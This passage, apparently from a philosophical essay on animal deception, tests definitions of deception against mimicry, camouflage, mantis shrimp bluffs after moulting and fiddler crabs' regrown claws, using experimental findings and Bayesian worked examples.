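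The results on the lawns varied with which birds turned up. A group at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland had more control. It let wild-caught great tits search a room of 57 square metres for almond slices in small paper envelopes. Envelopes with an inconspicuous mark blended into the paper floor, while bold marks indicated a bitter taste. Eira Ihalainen and colleagues found that moderately bitter mimics did not slow the birds' learning to avoid the bold mark. Speed and his Liverpool colleague Hannah Rowland then joined the Finnish group to measure how the prey fared, recording the first 50 envelopes that each bird chose. When the nastiest prey shared its mark with a milder one, both benefited. These results, published in *Nature* in 2007, did not support the quasi-Batesian effect.

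Speed and Rowland still consider the question open. The Liverpool experiment kept the total number of prey constant, whereas the Finnish one varied it. This difference could matter a good deal, because extra look-alikes may absorb some of the attacks that would otherwise fall on the nastier prey, while look-alikes that replace other food leave the birds with less choice. The Finnish experiment has better controls, but it shows only that a milder species can sometimes help a nastier one.

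None of the definitions can decide this dispute, because it concerns harm to the defended species, and they cover what happens between the sender and the receiver. A mildly distasteful species might deceive predators without harming the species it resembles or, in Speed's model, harm that species by weakening the aversion predators learn. Applying the definitions requires knowing whether an informed predator would eat the milder prey.

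For a bird that eats such prey only in small amounts, whether the pattern deceives it may change during the day. Suppose the milder species is worth 0.2 to a hungry bird that has eaten nothing distasteful, but −0.2 to one whose stomach is already full of toxins. In a wood with 5% of the nastier prey and 15% of the milder, both birds should avoid the pattern. A fully informed hungry bird would eat the milder prey, so the pattern deceives it on Skyrms's definition. The other bird would refuse the milder prey even if fully informed, so the pattern does not deceive it. Godfrey-Smith's test gives the same results, because if all the birds were hungry, they would no longer benefit from avoiding the pattern once the milder prey outnumbered the nastier by more than 25 to one, but if they were all full of toxins, they would benefit from avoiding it at any ratio.

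## Camouflage: deception without a signal

A hoverfly's stripes protect it because birds notice them. Many other animals avoid predators by going unnoticed or by being mistaken for something else, as when a bird takes a caterpillar for a twig. Artiga and Paternotte list geckos and stick insects among the paradigm cases of deception. But most of the definitions discussed so far require a signal, and it isn't obvious that a gecko on a tree trunk sends one.

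### Kinds of camouflage

In background matching, an animal resembles the surface behind it, so a predator may look straight at it without seeing a separate object. Peppered moths and flat-tailed geckos do this on bark. In masquerade, the predator sees the animal but mistakes it for something of no interest. Stick insects resemble twigs, and the common sea dragon resembles seaweed. Disruptive colouring creates false edges that make an animal's real outline hard to see. Transparent animals, such as the butterfly *Greta oto*, let the background show through part of their bodies.

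Rubin and Kawahara (2023), in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, distinguish crypsis from masquerade by the stage of perception each affects. Before a predator can recognise an object, it has to group the object's features and separate them from the surroundings. Crypsis, the general term for camouflage that prevents detection, disrupts this grouping. Masquerade leaves the grouping intact and affects the predator's judgement of what the object is.

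Font similarly distinguishes two kinds of error. Artiga and Paternotte report that he borrows the terms "failure of awareness" and "mistaken identification" from the biologist Vane-Wright, and puts background matching under the first. A bird that overlooks a camouflaged moth is unaware of it, but one that ignores a stick insect has seen it and mistaken it for a stick.

Some animals are hard to place on either side of this line. The sea slug *Caliphylla mediterranea* lives among the toxic alga it eats, and flaps on its body resemble the alga's filaments. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* notes that other researchers treated the slug as a mimic of a defended species, but that one could equally call it a masquerader. Some beetles carry a coat of debris that makes predatory ants less likely to detect them. According to *Passive debris cloaking in beetles provides non-visual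 camouflage against predatory ants*, the coat also makes ants less likely to attack the beetles they do detect, presumably because the ants mistake the beetles for bits of debris.

### Chicks that had met twigs

A bird that ignores a twig-like caterpillar may have failed to notice it or may have mistaken it for a twig, and its behaviour is the same in either case. In *Masquerade*, Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues (2010) distinguished between these explanations by presenting the same caterpillars to predators with different prior experience.

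The predators were domestic chicks. One group first encountered hawthorn branches, another hawthorn branches wrapped in purple thread, and a third an empty arena. The thread changed how the branches looked but not their shape or smell. Each chick then met either a hawthorn twig or a caterpillar of one of two species that resemble hawthorn twigs, the brimstone moth and the early thorn. The caterpillars lay in the open on a blank background.

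Chicks that had met natural branches took longer to attack the caterpillars than chicks in the other groups, and handled them for longer. Experience with twigs could hardly have made caterpillars on a blank background harder to see, so these chicks had probably seen them and taken them for twigs. The purple thread rules out the simpler explanation that any experience with branches makes chicks cautious.

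Accounts of the experiment differ on how strong the effect was. The University of Glasgow's *Why nature's way of avoiding detection is smarter than first appears* (2010) describes the experienced chicks as much less likely to attack, while other summaries report only that they were slower to attack. The difference matters because a delay saves a caterpillar only if the bird loses interest or moves on. NeuroDojo's *Hiding in plain sight* (2010) notes, citing the paper's supplementary material, that the researchers refrigerated the caterpillars to reduce their movement. A bird outdoors could use movement to tell a caterpillar from a twig.

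It is also unclear what the chicks had learned about twigs. NeuroDojo assumes they disliked the thorns, which would make the caterpillar rather like a harmless mimic of a defended species. Graeme Ruxton, one of the experimenters, says the chicks had learned that twigs are inedible and not worth pecking. The chick misidentifies the caterpillar under both explanations, but only Ruxton's implies that it mistakes the caterpillar for something that doesn't matter to it.

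Masquerade also works for predators. Rubin and Kawahara describe an experiment with ghost mantids, which look like dead leaves. The mantids caught more of the crickets that had already encountered dead leaves and found them harmless than of those that had not.

In a field experiment, *Functional and evolutionary synergy of trait components* tested leaf masquerade on wild birds, using artificial wings baited with mealworms and pinned to bark. The wings were leaf green, bark brown or an unnatural blue, and shaped like an oval leaf, a long leaf or a rectangle. The brown wings tested whether matching the bark was enough to protect the bait, and the blue wings tested whether birds avoided anything unfamiliar. Colour and shape both improved the disguise, and their combined effect was not just the sum of their separate effects.

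Denim and Tweed's *Masquerading caterpillars hide in plain sight* points out that the chick experiment does not exclude crypsis as a further benefit. A caterpillar might be hard to see on a branch and also pass for a twig once a bird has seen it. Skelhorn and Ruxton (2011), in *Mimicking multiple models*, tested this with larvae of the American peppered moth, whose appearance varies with the tree they live on. One experiment excluded the benefits of masquerade, so any remaining protection had to come from crypsis. The larvae still suffered fewer attacks on the tree species whose twigs they resembled than on another tree species. The same appearance can therefore cause a predator to overlook a caterpillar at one time and misidentify it at another. Under a definition that treats these errors differently, the caterpillar may count as deceptive only when it is misidentified.

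Posture matters as well as colour. In *The antipredator benefits of postural camouflage in peppered moth caterpillars*, 32 chicks each searched for a larva on a willow branch with eight twigs, in three consecutive trials. The larva rested in a twig-like posture for half the chicks and lay flat against the branch for the rest. Chicks were more likely to attack a twig before the larva when the larva was in the twig-like posture. They had evidently learned that something twig-shaped might be food, but could not tell the larva from the twigs.

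### Whether a caterpillar sends a signal

Artiga and Paternotte deny that such animals send signals. They cite a widely accepted definition by the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, on which a signal is an act or structure that

- alters the behaviour of other organisms;
- evolved because of that effect;
- is effective because the receiver's response has also evolved.

A twig-like caterpillar meets the first two conditions. Artiga and Paternotte argue that it fails the last, because predators have not evolved a response to it. They add that many theories require the sender and receiver to share some interest. They also argue that calling such traits signals would erase the distinction between signals and cues. A cue is something that can give an organism information but did not evolve to do so, such as the lengthening days that prompt some plants to flower.

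The argument from evolved responses needs care, because male *Photinus* did not evolve to respond to *Photuris* females either. They evolved to respond to *Photinus* females, and the predator exploits that response by copying those females' signal. A twig's appearance, by contrast, is only a cue. Birds can use it to identify the twig, but it did not evolve to inform them, so the caterpillar has no existing signal to copy. Biologists do not all use "signal" this way, however. The review *Finding a signal hidden among noise* describes masquerade as promoting misclassification "via a false signal".

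Fallis and Lewis propose counting twigs as "degenerate" senders. On this view, a twig and a twig-like caterpillar send the same signal, their appearance, and a bird has to decide whether to peck.

Suppose a bird faces 100 objects in a hedge, of which 90 are twigs, two are caterpillars that look like twigs, and eight are caterpillars that look like caterpillars. The bird gains 20 from eating a caterpillar and loses 1 in wasted time from pecking at a twig. A calibrated bird gives a twig-like object a 2/92 chance of being edible, or about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for an object it has not yet looked at. Its expected gain from pecking at the twig-like object is about −0.5, so it moves on. If the object is a disguised caterpillar, its appearance has made the bird less accurate about whether it is edible. Since the disguise evolved because birds pass over caterpillars that have it, the caterpillar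 is deceptive under the accuracy-based definition, as a harmless mimic is. As with mimicry, this result requires treating both kinds of caterpillar as a single state.

Godfrey-Smith's test gives the same result. If more than one twig-like object in 21 were a caterpillar, the bird would do better to peck at all of them. With 90 twigs in the hedge, five disguised caterpillars would be enough to exceed that threshold. The disguise would therefore stop working if it became much more common, so its use is non-maintaining.

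Experiments suggest that predators adjust in this way. Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues (2011), in *Density-dependent predation influences the evolution and behavior of masquerading prey*, studied chicks searching for twig-like caterpillars among twigs. According to the University of Exeter, chicks that had little success when they checked twigs became less likely to look, and they took much longer to find caterpillars when there were more twigs. The team also let caterpillars choose between a branch with plenty of food but few twigs and one with many twigs but no food. The caterpillars strongly preferred the twigs in daylight and moved to the food at night.

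This evidence qualifies a claim by Artiga and Paternotte, who think that the frequency-dependent dynamics of mimicry do not apply to masquerade because the copied objects are usually not living. They are right that twigs are not harmed when birds learn to peck at them, and do not evolve a new appearance in response. But a bird's learning depends on how often twig-like objects turn out to be food, whether or not the rest are alive.

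Treating twigs as senders helps less with theories of false content. Skyrms and Barrett, like Shea and colleagues, derive a signal's meaning from cases in which both parties gain, but a twig gains nothing, whatever the bird does. On these theories, the caterpillar's appearance has no meaning, so it cannot falsely mean "this is a twig".

Artiga and Paternotte's definition avoids this problem because it requires a false representation in the bird, not a false signal. A chick that is familiar with twigs enters the state that a twig would cause, and the state is false because the object is a caterpillar. The chicks that had never encountered a natural twig probably could not enter that state. Although the caterpillar's appearance deceived none of those chicks, it was still deceptive by this definition because its function was the same.

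So deception does not seem to need a signal in the biologists' sense. One can either apply the signalling game to things that are not signals, as Fallis and Lewis do, or define deception by its effect on the receiver. The choice makes little practical difference for masquerade, because the bird misjudges the object it sees in either case.

### A search that finds nothing

A well-matched moth gives the bird no object to misjudge. One can still treat the result of a search as a signal, because a calibrated predator that has looked and seen nothing should change its estimate of whether prey is there. Suppose that a patch of bark holds a moth with a probability of 0.30, and that a bird searching the patch finds the moth, if there is one, with probability d. The bird never sees a moth that isn't there. By Bayes' rule,

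P(moth | nothing seen) = 0.30 × (1 − d) / (0.30 × (1 − d) + 0.70)

The table gives the results for a perfectly camouflaged moth, an imperfectly camouflaged one, and a conspicuous one. The last two columns give the bird's inaccuracy when a moth is actually on the bark. Before the search, the inaccuracy is 1.74 bits by the logarithmic rule and 0.98 by the Brier rule.

| Moth | Chance that the bird finds it (d) | Chance of a moth after seeing nothing | Logarithmic inaccuracy | Brier inaccuracy |
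|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly camouflaged | 0 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Imperfectly camouflaged | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| Conspicuous | 0.90 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 1.84 |

An unsuccessful search misleads the bird slightly if the moth's camouflage is imperfect, and not at all if it is perfect, because a bird that knows it could never see the moth learns nothing from failing to see it. The bird is misled most when it overlooks a conspicuous moth, although the moth has done nothing to cause the mistake. A test based purely on accuracy therefore ranks these cases almost backwards. Under such a test, natural selection for better camouflage would make moths less misleading.

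Requiring that the benefit not be accidental solves part of the problem. The conspicuous moth benefits when a bird overlooks it, but that benefit doesn't explain the moth's appearance, so the bird is mistaken but not deceived. Skyrms's definition might also exclude this case because it requires the sender to send misinformation systematically, and a conspicuous moth escapes notice only one time in ten. Neither condition helps with perfect camouflage, which fails to qualify as deception because it does not mislead at all.

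The case for calling the imperfect moth deceptive is stronger, because the small drop in probability can change what the bird does. Suppose that a search uses 1 unit of energy and a moth provides 18. The first search is worthwhile, because it brings in 0.30 × 0.20 × 18, or 1.08, on average. After it fails, a second search would bring in only 0.92, so the bird leaves. It would have kept looking if it had known that there was a moth. The moth survives because the failed search made the bird's estimate less accurate.

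Whether perfect camouflage counts as deception also depends on what other prey the bird might find. Suppose the same 0.30 chance of prey is divided equally between a perfectly camouflaged species and a conspicuous one that the bird finds nine times in ten when it is present. After a search that finds nothing, a calibrated bird should lower its estimate of the chance of prey to 0.165/0.865, or 0.19. If a perfectly camouflaged moth is there, the bird is now less accurate about whether the bark holds any food. The moth benefits because seeing nothing is good evidence that the conspicuous species is absent. Perfect camouflage leaves the bird's accuracy intact only where the bird has no reason to expect that looking will help, which is probably rare.

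This result again depends on merging states. If the bird keeps separate probabilities for the two species, its probability for the camouflaged one rises from 0.15 to 0.17, and the failed search makes the bird slightly more accurate by the logarithmic rule. But both species are food, so the bird has no reason to distinguish them when it decides whether to stay.

Even a single perfectly camouflaged species can badly mislead a bird that has not adapted to camouflage. If the bird assumes that it finds a moth nine times in ten when one is there, it will lower its estimate of the probability that a moth is present to 0.04 after every failed search, even when the moth was impossible to find. This matches Fallis and Lewis's view that firefly mimicry was deceptive when it was new.

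### Misleading and keeping in the dark

If the bird knows that its prey is invisible, Fallis and Lewis would have to say that the moth keeps the bird in the dark without deceiving it, as they say of the *Photuris* female and the male she answers. The distinction is easier to accept for the moth, because a perfectly camouflaged moth leaves the bird as it would have been if it had never looked, whereas a *Photuris* reply makes the male do something he would not otherwise have done.

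Someone who thinks the moth does deceive can point to what the bird would otherwise have known. When a moth is there, a search either finds it, which reduces the bird's inaccuracy to zero, or fails. Measured by the logarithmic rule and averaged over both outcomes, the bird's inaccuracy after searching is 0.46 bits for a conspicuous moth, 1.58 for an imperfectly camouflaged one and 1.74 for a perfectly camouflaged one. Better camouflage therefore deprives the bird of more information. This comparison puts the cases in the expected order, and it no longer counts a conspicuous moth as deceptive just because a bird happens to miss it.

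It isn't clear, though, why the baseline for this comparison should be a conspicuous moth. A moth also escapes notice if it is far away, behind a leaf or very small. One could count only differences that evolved because they prevent detection. That would exclude distance and chance, but it would include a mouse's evolved habit of living in burrows. Few people would say that a mouse in its burrow is deceiving the owl overhead, or that a man who keeps his savings in a locked drawer is deceiving burglars, though he may be if he leaves an empty wallet on the table.

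Artiga and Paternotte raise a different objection, that if ignorance counted as deception, probably all mimicry would be deceptive, including Müllerian mimicry. This is less convincing. A bird would eat the moth if it knew about it, but would leave a distasteful butterfly alone even if it knew which of the two species it had found. One could therefore count concealment as deception only when the hidden facts would change what the receiver does. Artiga and Paternotte can't easily accept this repair, because they want a definition that doesn't refer to costs and benefits, and these facts matter to the bird because of its payoffs.

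Artiga and Paternotte conclude that some background matching is deceptive and some is not, though they think little depends on the answer. A trait might cause a false representation, keep one in place, or prevent a true one from forming, and they tentatively count only the first two as deception. A moth that matches the bark deceives a bird that already represents the bark as having no prey on it, because the moth keeps that false representation in place. If the bird has no representation of prey at all, the moth only prevents it from forming a true one, which is not deception on their account.

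This matters, however, because they had included geckos among the paradigm cases that a definition ought to cover. Whether a gecko deceives now depends on what a particular predator represents when it sees bare bark, and an experiment to find that out would be hard to design. Skelhorn and his colleagues could vary whether their chicks had encountered twigs, but nobody knows how to raise one group of birds that represents the absence of prey and another that merely fails to represent its presence.

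Artiga and Paternotte mention in a footnote that it might be enough for a deceptive trait to make a false representation more probable, as when a false forecast strengthens a belief somebody already holds. Applying this to the search example brings back the original difficulty, because only the poorer camouflage would count. Seeing nothing raises the probability of "no moth" from 0.70 to 0.74 when camouflage is imperfect but leaves it at 0.70 when camouflage is perfect.

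Under Krstić's analysis, a conspicuous moth that a bird overlooks isn't deceptive, because it has no trait whose function is to mislead. But the analysis doesn't settle whether perfect camouflage is deceptive, because that depends on whether keeping a bird ignorant counts as misleading it.

Disruptive colouring and transparency are hard cases for the requirement that deception involve copying. Artiga and Paternotte exclude disruptive colouring from mimicry because the markings do not resemble any particular thing, so it can't be deceptive on their definition. But if a bird sees a false edge across a moth's wing and misjudges the moth's shape, it has a false representation that the markings evolved to produce. That seems closer to deception than to a failure to notice anything. Artiga and Paternotte leave transparency undecided. A transparent butterfly does not copy the leaf behind it, yet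 it puts a predator in much the same state as the leaf alone would. The search calculation is the same for this butterfly as for a moth on bark, because the only fact about the prey in the formula is how often the predator finds it.

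## Mantis shrimps that threaten while they cannot fight

A newly moulted mantis shrimp often threatens intruders by spreading its weapons, although it cannot use them. The sender and receiver belong to the same species, and each animal is helpless for a few days after a moult and well armed the rest of the time. The bluff is a less obvious case of deception than it appears, because newly moulted animals make the threat much more often than armoured ones do, and an intruder that knew this should treat the threat as a sign of weakness.

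### Weapons, cavities and moulting

Mantis shrimps, or stomatopods, are marine crustaceans. *Gonodactylus bredini* (now *Neogonodactylus bredini*) is about two inches long and lives in cavities in coral rubble. Green (2018), in *The Behavior and Energetics of Ritualized Weapon Use in Mantis Shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, explains that the animals feed, mate and brood their eggs in these cavities, and that the supply of cavities is the main limit on population size. The animals fight over cavities with a pair of enlarged limbs, which they also use as clubs to break open hard-shelled prey. A strike can deliver a force more than a thousand times the animal's own weight.

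A resident may meet an intruder with the meral spread, a threat display in which it leans out of the cavity and holds its clubs out to the sides. This exposes the meral spot, a coloured patch on each limb. A mantis shrimp cannot strike while it holds this posture. If neither animal gives way, they trade blows, and each usually blocks them with its telson, an armoured tailplate that it coils in front of its body.

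Like all crustaceans, a mantis shrimp periodically sheds its hard covering, and the new one is soft at first. According to Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, it stays soft for four to ten days, during which the animal cannot hurt a hard-shelled intruder. Sunjian, in *Deception in Stomatopods*, adds that a soft animal would badly injure itself if it used its clubs.

### How soft residents respond to intruders

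Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell reported in 1983 that newly moulted mantis shrimps bluff. They let a resident settle in a cavity in a 30 cm arena, then added a hard-shelled intruder. Mykietiak reports that newly moulted residents made threat displays in 15 of 17 trials (88%), while armoured residents did so in only 4 of 19 (21%) and tended to attack instead. When an intruder challenged the bluff, the soft resident always fled.

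Eldridge Adams, then a student of Caldwell's, later watched hundreds of contests between *G. bredini* in Panama. The University of Rochester quotes him as saying that threats by soft animals "often drive off opponents", although an opponent that fought would readily kill them. Adams and Caldwell reported in 1990 that the number of displays and strikes varied with the opponent's relative size. In experiments Sunjian describes, soft residents displayed more to intruders their own size or smaller, and commonly abandoned the cavity to much larger ones.

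Many of the soft residents that displayed kept their cavities, while those that didn't display were much more likely to be injured and evicted. This comparison probably exaggerates the display's effect. Soft residents display less to large intruders, so those that don't display tend to face more dangerous opponents. A fairer test would compare displaying and non-displaying residents that faced intruders of the same relative size.

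### Evenly matched animals in armour

Green and Patek (2015), in *Contests with deadly weapons*, studied the threat display in animals that were all able to fight. They staged 34 contests over an artificial burrow between animals of the same sex and nearly the same length, excluding any that had moulted within the past week. They expected the display to settle most contests, but 33 of the 34 escalated to strikes, including 17 of the 18 in which an animal displayed. Of the 227 strikes, 214 landed on a coiled telson. Winners struck more often than losers but no harder.

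The display also did not show how hard an animal could hit. Green and Patek measured three parts of the striking limb that an opponent can see during the display, and the most informative one accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in force. The meral spot may be a better guide, at least in the related species *N. oerstedii*. *Differences in signal contrast and camouflage among different colour variations* cites earlier findings that animals with darker spots have greater weapon performance and that opponents assess the spot during contests. It suggests that diet may link the spot's colour to the animal's strength. If a soft animal keeps a dark spot, it signals strength that it temporarily lacks. *Multimodal signals* reports that intruders behaved more aggressively when researchers reduced the ultraviolet reflectance of residents' spots. Win rates did not change, presumably because the residents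 could still fight. A soft resident cannot fight, so it has only its signals to deter an intruder.

Caldwell had reservations about the 2015 contests. He told Live Science that residents usually win in his own experiments with size-matched animals. Residents in the 2015 contests had no advantage, so the burrow may not have been worth much to them. He also said that most sparring is between animals that differ in size, injury or moult stage. *Mutual assessment during ritualized fighting in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)* (Green and Patek, 2018) added 35 contests between animals paired without regard to size. An intruder needed to outweigh the resident by about half the average body mass to have an even chance of winning. In a typical contest, the display came after the animals approached and before they traded blows, as one would expect if it provided preliminary information. But these animals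 were also armoured, so neither study could show whether the display helps an intruder tell an armoured resident from a soft one.

Caldwell also said that opponents quickly discover and exploit any weakness in a mantis shrimp's strike. A bluff therefore has to work before the animals exchange blows, and the display almost never ended a contest that early between equally armoured animals. Bluffs may work mainly on intruders that already have a reason to hesitate.

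### When weak animals threaten more often

Suppose that 15% of residents are newly moulted, and let r_m and r_a be the rates at which moulted and armoured residents display. For a calibrated intruder, Bayes' rule gives

P(moulted | display) = 0.15 r_m / (0.15 r_m + 0.85 r_a)

The table applies this to two invented pairs of rates and to the rates that Steger and Caldwell found. The last two columns give the intruder's inaccuracy when the resident really is moulted. Before the display, this inaccuracy is 2.74 bits by the logarithmic rule and 1.45 by the Brier rule.

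| Display rate, moulted | Display rate, armoured | Chance of "moulted" after a display | Logarithmic inaccuracy | Brier inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.07 | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.26 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| 88% (15 of 17) | 21% (4 of 19) | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

A bluff meets the accuracy-based definition of deception only if armoured animals display more often than moulted ones, because the display then makes the intruder's belief less accurate. In the experiment, moulted animals displayed more often. At those rates, a display nearly triples the chance that the resident is soft, so a bluff makes the intruder's belief more accurate. The samples are small, but the difference between 15 of 17 and 4 of 19 is too large to put down to chance.

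Skyrms's definition counts the firefly and the harmless mimic as deceptive, but not the soft mantis shrimp's bluff. His payoff conditions hold, because a fully informed intruder would attack and take the cavity. But there are only two states, soft and armoured, and the display raises the probability of the true one, soft, and lowers that of the false one, so it contains no misinformation. An armoured resident's display does contain misinformation, because it lowers the intruder's probability for "armoured" from 0.85 to 0.57 although the resident is armoured. If displaying also tends to spare the armoured resident a fight, the accuracy-based definition calls its threat deceptive and the soft animal's bluff honest, which is surely the wrong way round.

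Whether a bluff misleads an intruder or leaves it better informed may depend on the intruder's size. A soft resident that would display to a small intruder often flees from a much larger one. If only 20% of soft residents stand and display to a large intruder, while half of the armoured ones do, the first row of the table applies. Bluffs would then mislead large intruders, which meet few of them, but leave small intruders, which meet many, better informed.

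It is also unclear why the bluff ever works. If a display makes it more likely that the resident is soft, it gives an intruder more reason to attack. One possible answer is that doing nothing would be worse. Armoured residents that don't display mostly attack, which a soft resident cannot do. If armoured residents always either displayed or attacked, an idle resident would certainly be soft, and by displaying it would lower the intruder's estimate of the probability that it is soft from 1 to 0.43. On Fallis and Lewis's view, it would then be keeping the intruder in the dark. But this answer requires armoured residents to be idle less than about 3% of the time. If one of the 19 had done nothing, the probability that an idle resident was soft would be only 0.28, and a display would still be stronger evidence of softness than doing nothing.

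### Ability, readiness or value

So far the states have been "moulted" and "armoured", which treats the display as information about the ability to strike. Biologists more often describe it as a signal of aggressive motivation. Sunjian mentions that females guarding eggs are more aggressive and display more than usual, which suggests that the display is related to readiness to fight or to how much the resident values its cavity.

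Suppose that armoured residents display only if they are determined to fight, and that the others would give up the cavity if an intruder pressed them. The shares in this table are invented, but the overall display rates for moulted and armoured residents are still Steger and Caldwell's.

| Resident | Share before a display | Share after a display | Can strike | Will fight | Values the cavity highly |
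|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly moulted | 0.15 | 0.43 | No | No | Yes |
| Armoured, determined | 0.45 | 0.57 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Armoured, half-hearted | 0.40 | 0 | Yes | No | No |

If the display is about ability, the result is the same as before. A soft resident's display raises the probability that it cannot strike, which is true, from 0.15 to 0.43.

If the display is about readiness to fight, the true state is "will give way". The display lowers the probability of that state from 0.55 to 0.43 and increases the intruder's inaccuracy, from 0.86 bits to 1.23 by the logarithmic rule and from 0.41 to 0.66 by the Brier rule. The bluff is therefore deceptive under both Skyrms's definition and the accuracy-based one. It can also change what the intruder does. If an intruder gains as much by driving out a resident that gives way as it loses in a fight, it should attack when the chance of a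 fight is 0.45, as it is before the display, and retreat when the chance is 0.57, as it is afterwards. A perfectly calibrated intruder therefore retreats from the display even though it knows that soft animals display more often.

Readiness is preferable here because it follows the rule that gave sensible verdicts for the harmless mimics, which merged the states in which the receiver should do the same thing. An intruder should attack a half-hearted resident as well as a soft one, so the rule merges those two states. If all three kinds of resident remain separate states, the bluff makes the intruder more accurate by both rules.

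However, the display raises the chance of a fight only if more than about a third of armoured residents would otherwise give way without fighting. Steger and Caldwell's residents don't fit this condition well, since the armoured ones that didn't display tended to attack. In the study that the University of Exeter describes, armoured residents won 69% of their fights and so lost their cavities in nearly a third, but only after fighting. In the 2015 contests, strikes followed in 17 of the 18 with a display and in all 16 without one, so the display didn't help an opponent predict whether a fight was coming.

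According to *Behavior and morphology combine to influence energy dissipation in mantis shrimp (Stomatopoda)*, mantis shrimps hit relatively small opponents with slower and less energetic strikes. An intruder that receives a weak blow may therefore be facing either an animal that cannot strike hard or one that sees no need to.

The display could instead be about how much the resident values the cavity. In the table, it raises the probability that the resident values the cavity highly from 0.60 to 1. The soft resident does value it highly, because it would be exposed to many dangers without shelter, so the bluff conveys no misinformation. According to Green's research page at UC Santa Barbara, mantis shrimp contestants assess the resource as well as each other. An intruder could reasonably infer from a high value that the resident will fight hard, and the inference would fail only if the resident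 were soft. The bluff would then resemble a true statement that someone makes to lead a listener to a false conclusion.

Definitions based on false content also depend on which of these meanings the display has, and theories of content give different answers. Birch takes a signal's meaning from the nearest arrangement in which each state has its own signal. At Steger and Caldwell's rates, about 20 residents in 100 would have to change their behaviour for all soft animals and no others to use the display, and about 80 for all armoured animals and no others to use it. The first arrangement is nearer, so on Birch's account the display means "I am soft", which makes the bluff true and every threat from an armoured resident false.

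Skyrms and Barrett look for encounters in which both parties gain. When an armoured resident is ready to fight and the intruder would lose, both benefit if the intruder leaves. On their account, the display therefore means something like "I am ready to fight", and a soft animal's display is false. This seems the better result. It is also consistent with the view that a receiver's state represents whatever must be present for the receiver to benefit from its response, because an intruder benefits from retreating only if the resident would fight.

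Under McWhirter's test, the result depends on how one describes the individual sender. If intruders knew that the animal was soft today, they would be certain that it couldn't strike, so the display is a misuse. Over its whole life, though, the animal may behave exactly like every other mantis shrimp, displaying often when soft and seldom when armoured. Intruders would then learn nothing new from knowing its habits, and there would be no misuse. This ambiguity didn't arise for the fireflies, because a *Photuris* never becomes a *Photinus*.

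Godfrey-Smith's test also gives a mixed result. In the population above, intruders should stop retreating once more than half of all displays come from residents that won't fight. If every soft animal displayed, that share would reach only 46%, so by Fallis and Lewis's formula their use of the display does not undermine it. But if half-hearted residents began to display too, about five in every 100 residents would push the share past half. The bluff is therefore maintaining if the state is defined as "newly moulted", but non-maintaining if it is defined as "will give way".

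### Why opponents still retreat

Many biologists thought that bluffing within a species could not last, because opponents would learn to ignore threats. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons answered them in 1995 with a model in which each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's, as in poker. Noble's *Tough guys don't dance* explains that a weak animal takes a special risk by threatening, because its opponent is likely to injure it seriously if the threat fails. But it also gains proportionately more than a strong animal if the threat succeeds. In the resulting stable arrangement, the strongest and weakest animals threaten, and those of intermediate strength do not. Opponents sometimes retreat because a threat may come from one of the strongest animals, which would be dangerous to attack.

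The threat in this model is structured like the display in the three-way table. It rules out a resident of middling strength and makes both a very weak and a very strong one more likely. An intruder that could beat any resident except the strongest becomes less accurate about whether it would win, even if it becomes more accurate about the resident's strength. The model therefore shows how a bluff can persist among well-adapted opponents, but it doesn't by itself establish whether the bluff is deceptive.

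Under other models, the display could be honest. Noble describes one by Hurd (1997) in which animals have two signals and weak animals use the more costly one to advertise their weakness honestly. This would fit the finding that soft residents display more, and it matches the meaning that Birch's rule assigns. It fits less well with what happens after the display, because a resident that advertised its weakness to a stronger intruder should lose its cavity, but many soft residents kept theirs.

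Noble tested such models with a simulation in which animals of varying strength competed for a resource and could see each other moving towards attack or retreat. Honest signals of strength did not evolve. Strong animals almost always opened aggressively, while weak ones sometimes advanced and sometimes backed away. Noble calls these advances attempted bluffs, but weaker animals won hardly more often than in a version where the contestants couldn't see each other. However, the simulation is a poor guide to moulting mantis shrimps, because the resource was worth the same to every animal and the injury from a blow depended only on the attacker's strength. The simulation therefore left out the extra value of a cavity to a soft animal and the extra danger of defending it, the features that make bluffing stable in Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model.

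## Fiddler crabs and crayfish with large, weak claws

A male fiddler crab that loses his large claw may carry a weaker replacement for the rest of his life, whereas a mantis shrimp that bluffs after a moult can fight again within days. Other crabs apparently cannot see the difference between the replacement and an original claw. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000), in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, believed this was the first known dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight rivals. But the replacement may be weak only because regrowing muscle takes a lot of resources, in which case some definitions would not count it as deceptive.

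### How the claw grows back

A male fiddler crab has one small claw for feeding and one large claw that can make up 40% of his body mass. He waves the large claw to attract females and uses it to grapple with other males over burrows. If a predator seizes it or a fight goes badly, he can shed it and grow another.

The new claw needs several moults to reach full length. Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2024, *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait*) made 60 males of the South American species *Leptuca uruguayensis* shed their large claws in the laboratory. After one moult, the replacements were still small, roughly in proportion to the crabs' bodies. The team did the same to 12 small males on a mudflat and kept each in its own enclosure from October to March, long enough to moult more than once. Their new claws became large for their bodies but remained less robust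 than average.

The muscle that closes the claw is in its palm. A regrown claw has a smaller palm and longer, thinner fingers, so it can be as long as an original claw with less muscle. The long fingers weaken it further, because the claw is a lever:

force at the tip = force of the muscle × (height of the movable finger / length of the movable finger)

If the finger is a fifth longer but no higher, the same muscle produces a sixth less force at the tip. In the Australian species *Uca vomeris*, regrown claws have less muscle than original claws of the same size, and they also produce less force for the same amount of muscle. Three enzymes that help supply the muscle with energy are about equally active in both kinds of claw, so the extra weakness is probably not due to a poorer energy supply.

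The share of males with regrown claws varies widely. Reaney, Milner and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of claw regeneration on territory ownership and mating success*, found regrown claws on 20 of 269 male *Uca mjoebergi* near Darwin, or 7.4%. The share was 3.9% among small males and 10.7% among large ones, presumably because larger crabs are older and have had more time to lose a claw. In *Uca annulipes*, Backwell and colleagues reported a share of up to 44%, and most other estimates lie between 10% and 45%.

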